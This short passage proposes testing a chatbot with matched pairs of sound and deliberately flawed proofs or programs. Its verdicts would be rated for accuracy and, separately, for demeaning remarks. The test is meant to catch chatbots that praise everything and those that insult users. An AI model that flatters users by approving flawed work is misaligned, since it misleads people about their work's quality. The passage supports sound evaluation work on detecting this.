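A better test would use work of known quality. The developer could give the chatbot matching pairs of proofs or programs, one sound and one with a planted error, and separately rate whether its verdict is correct and whether it says anything demeaning about the user. These ratings would detect both chatbots that praise everything and chatbots that insult people.
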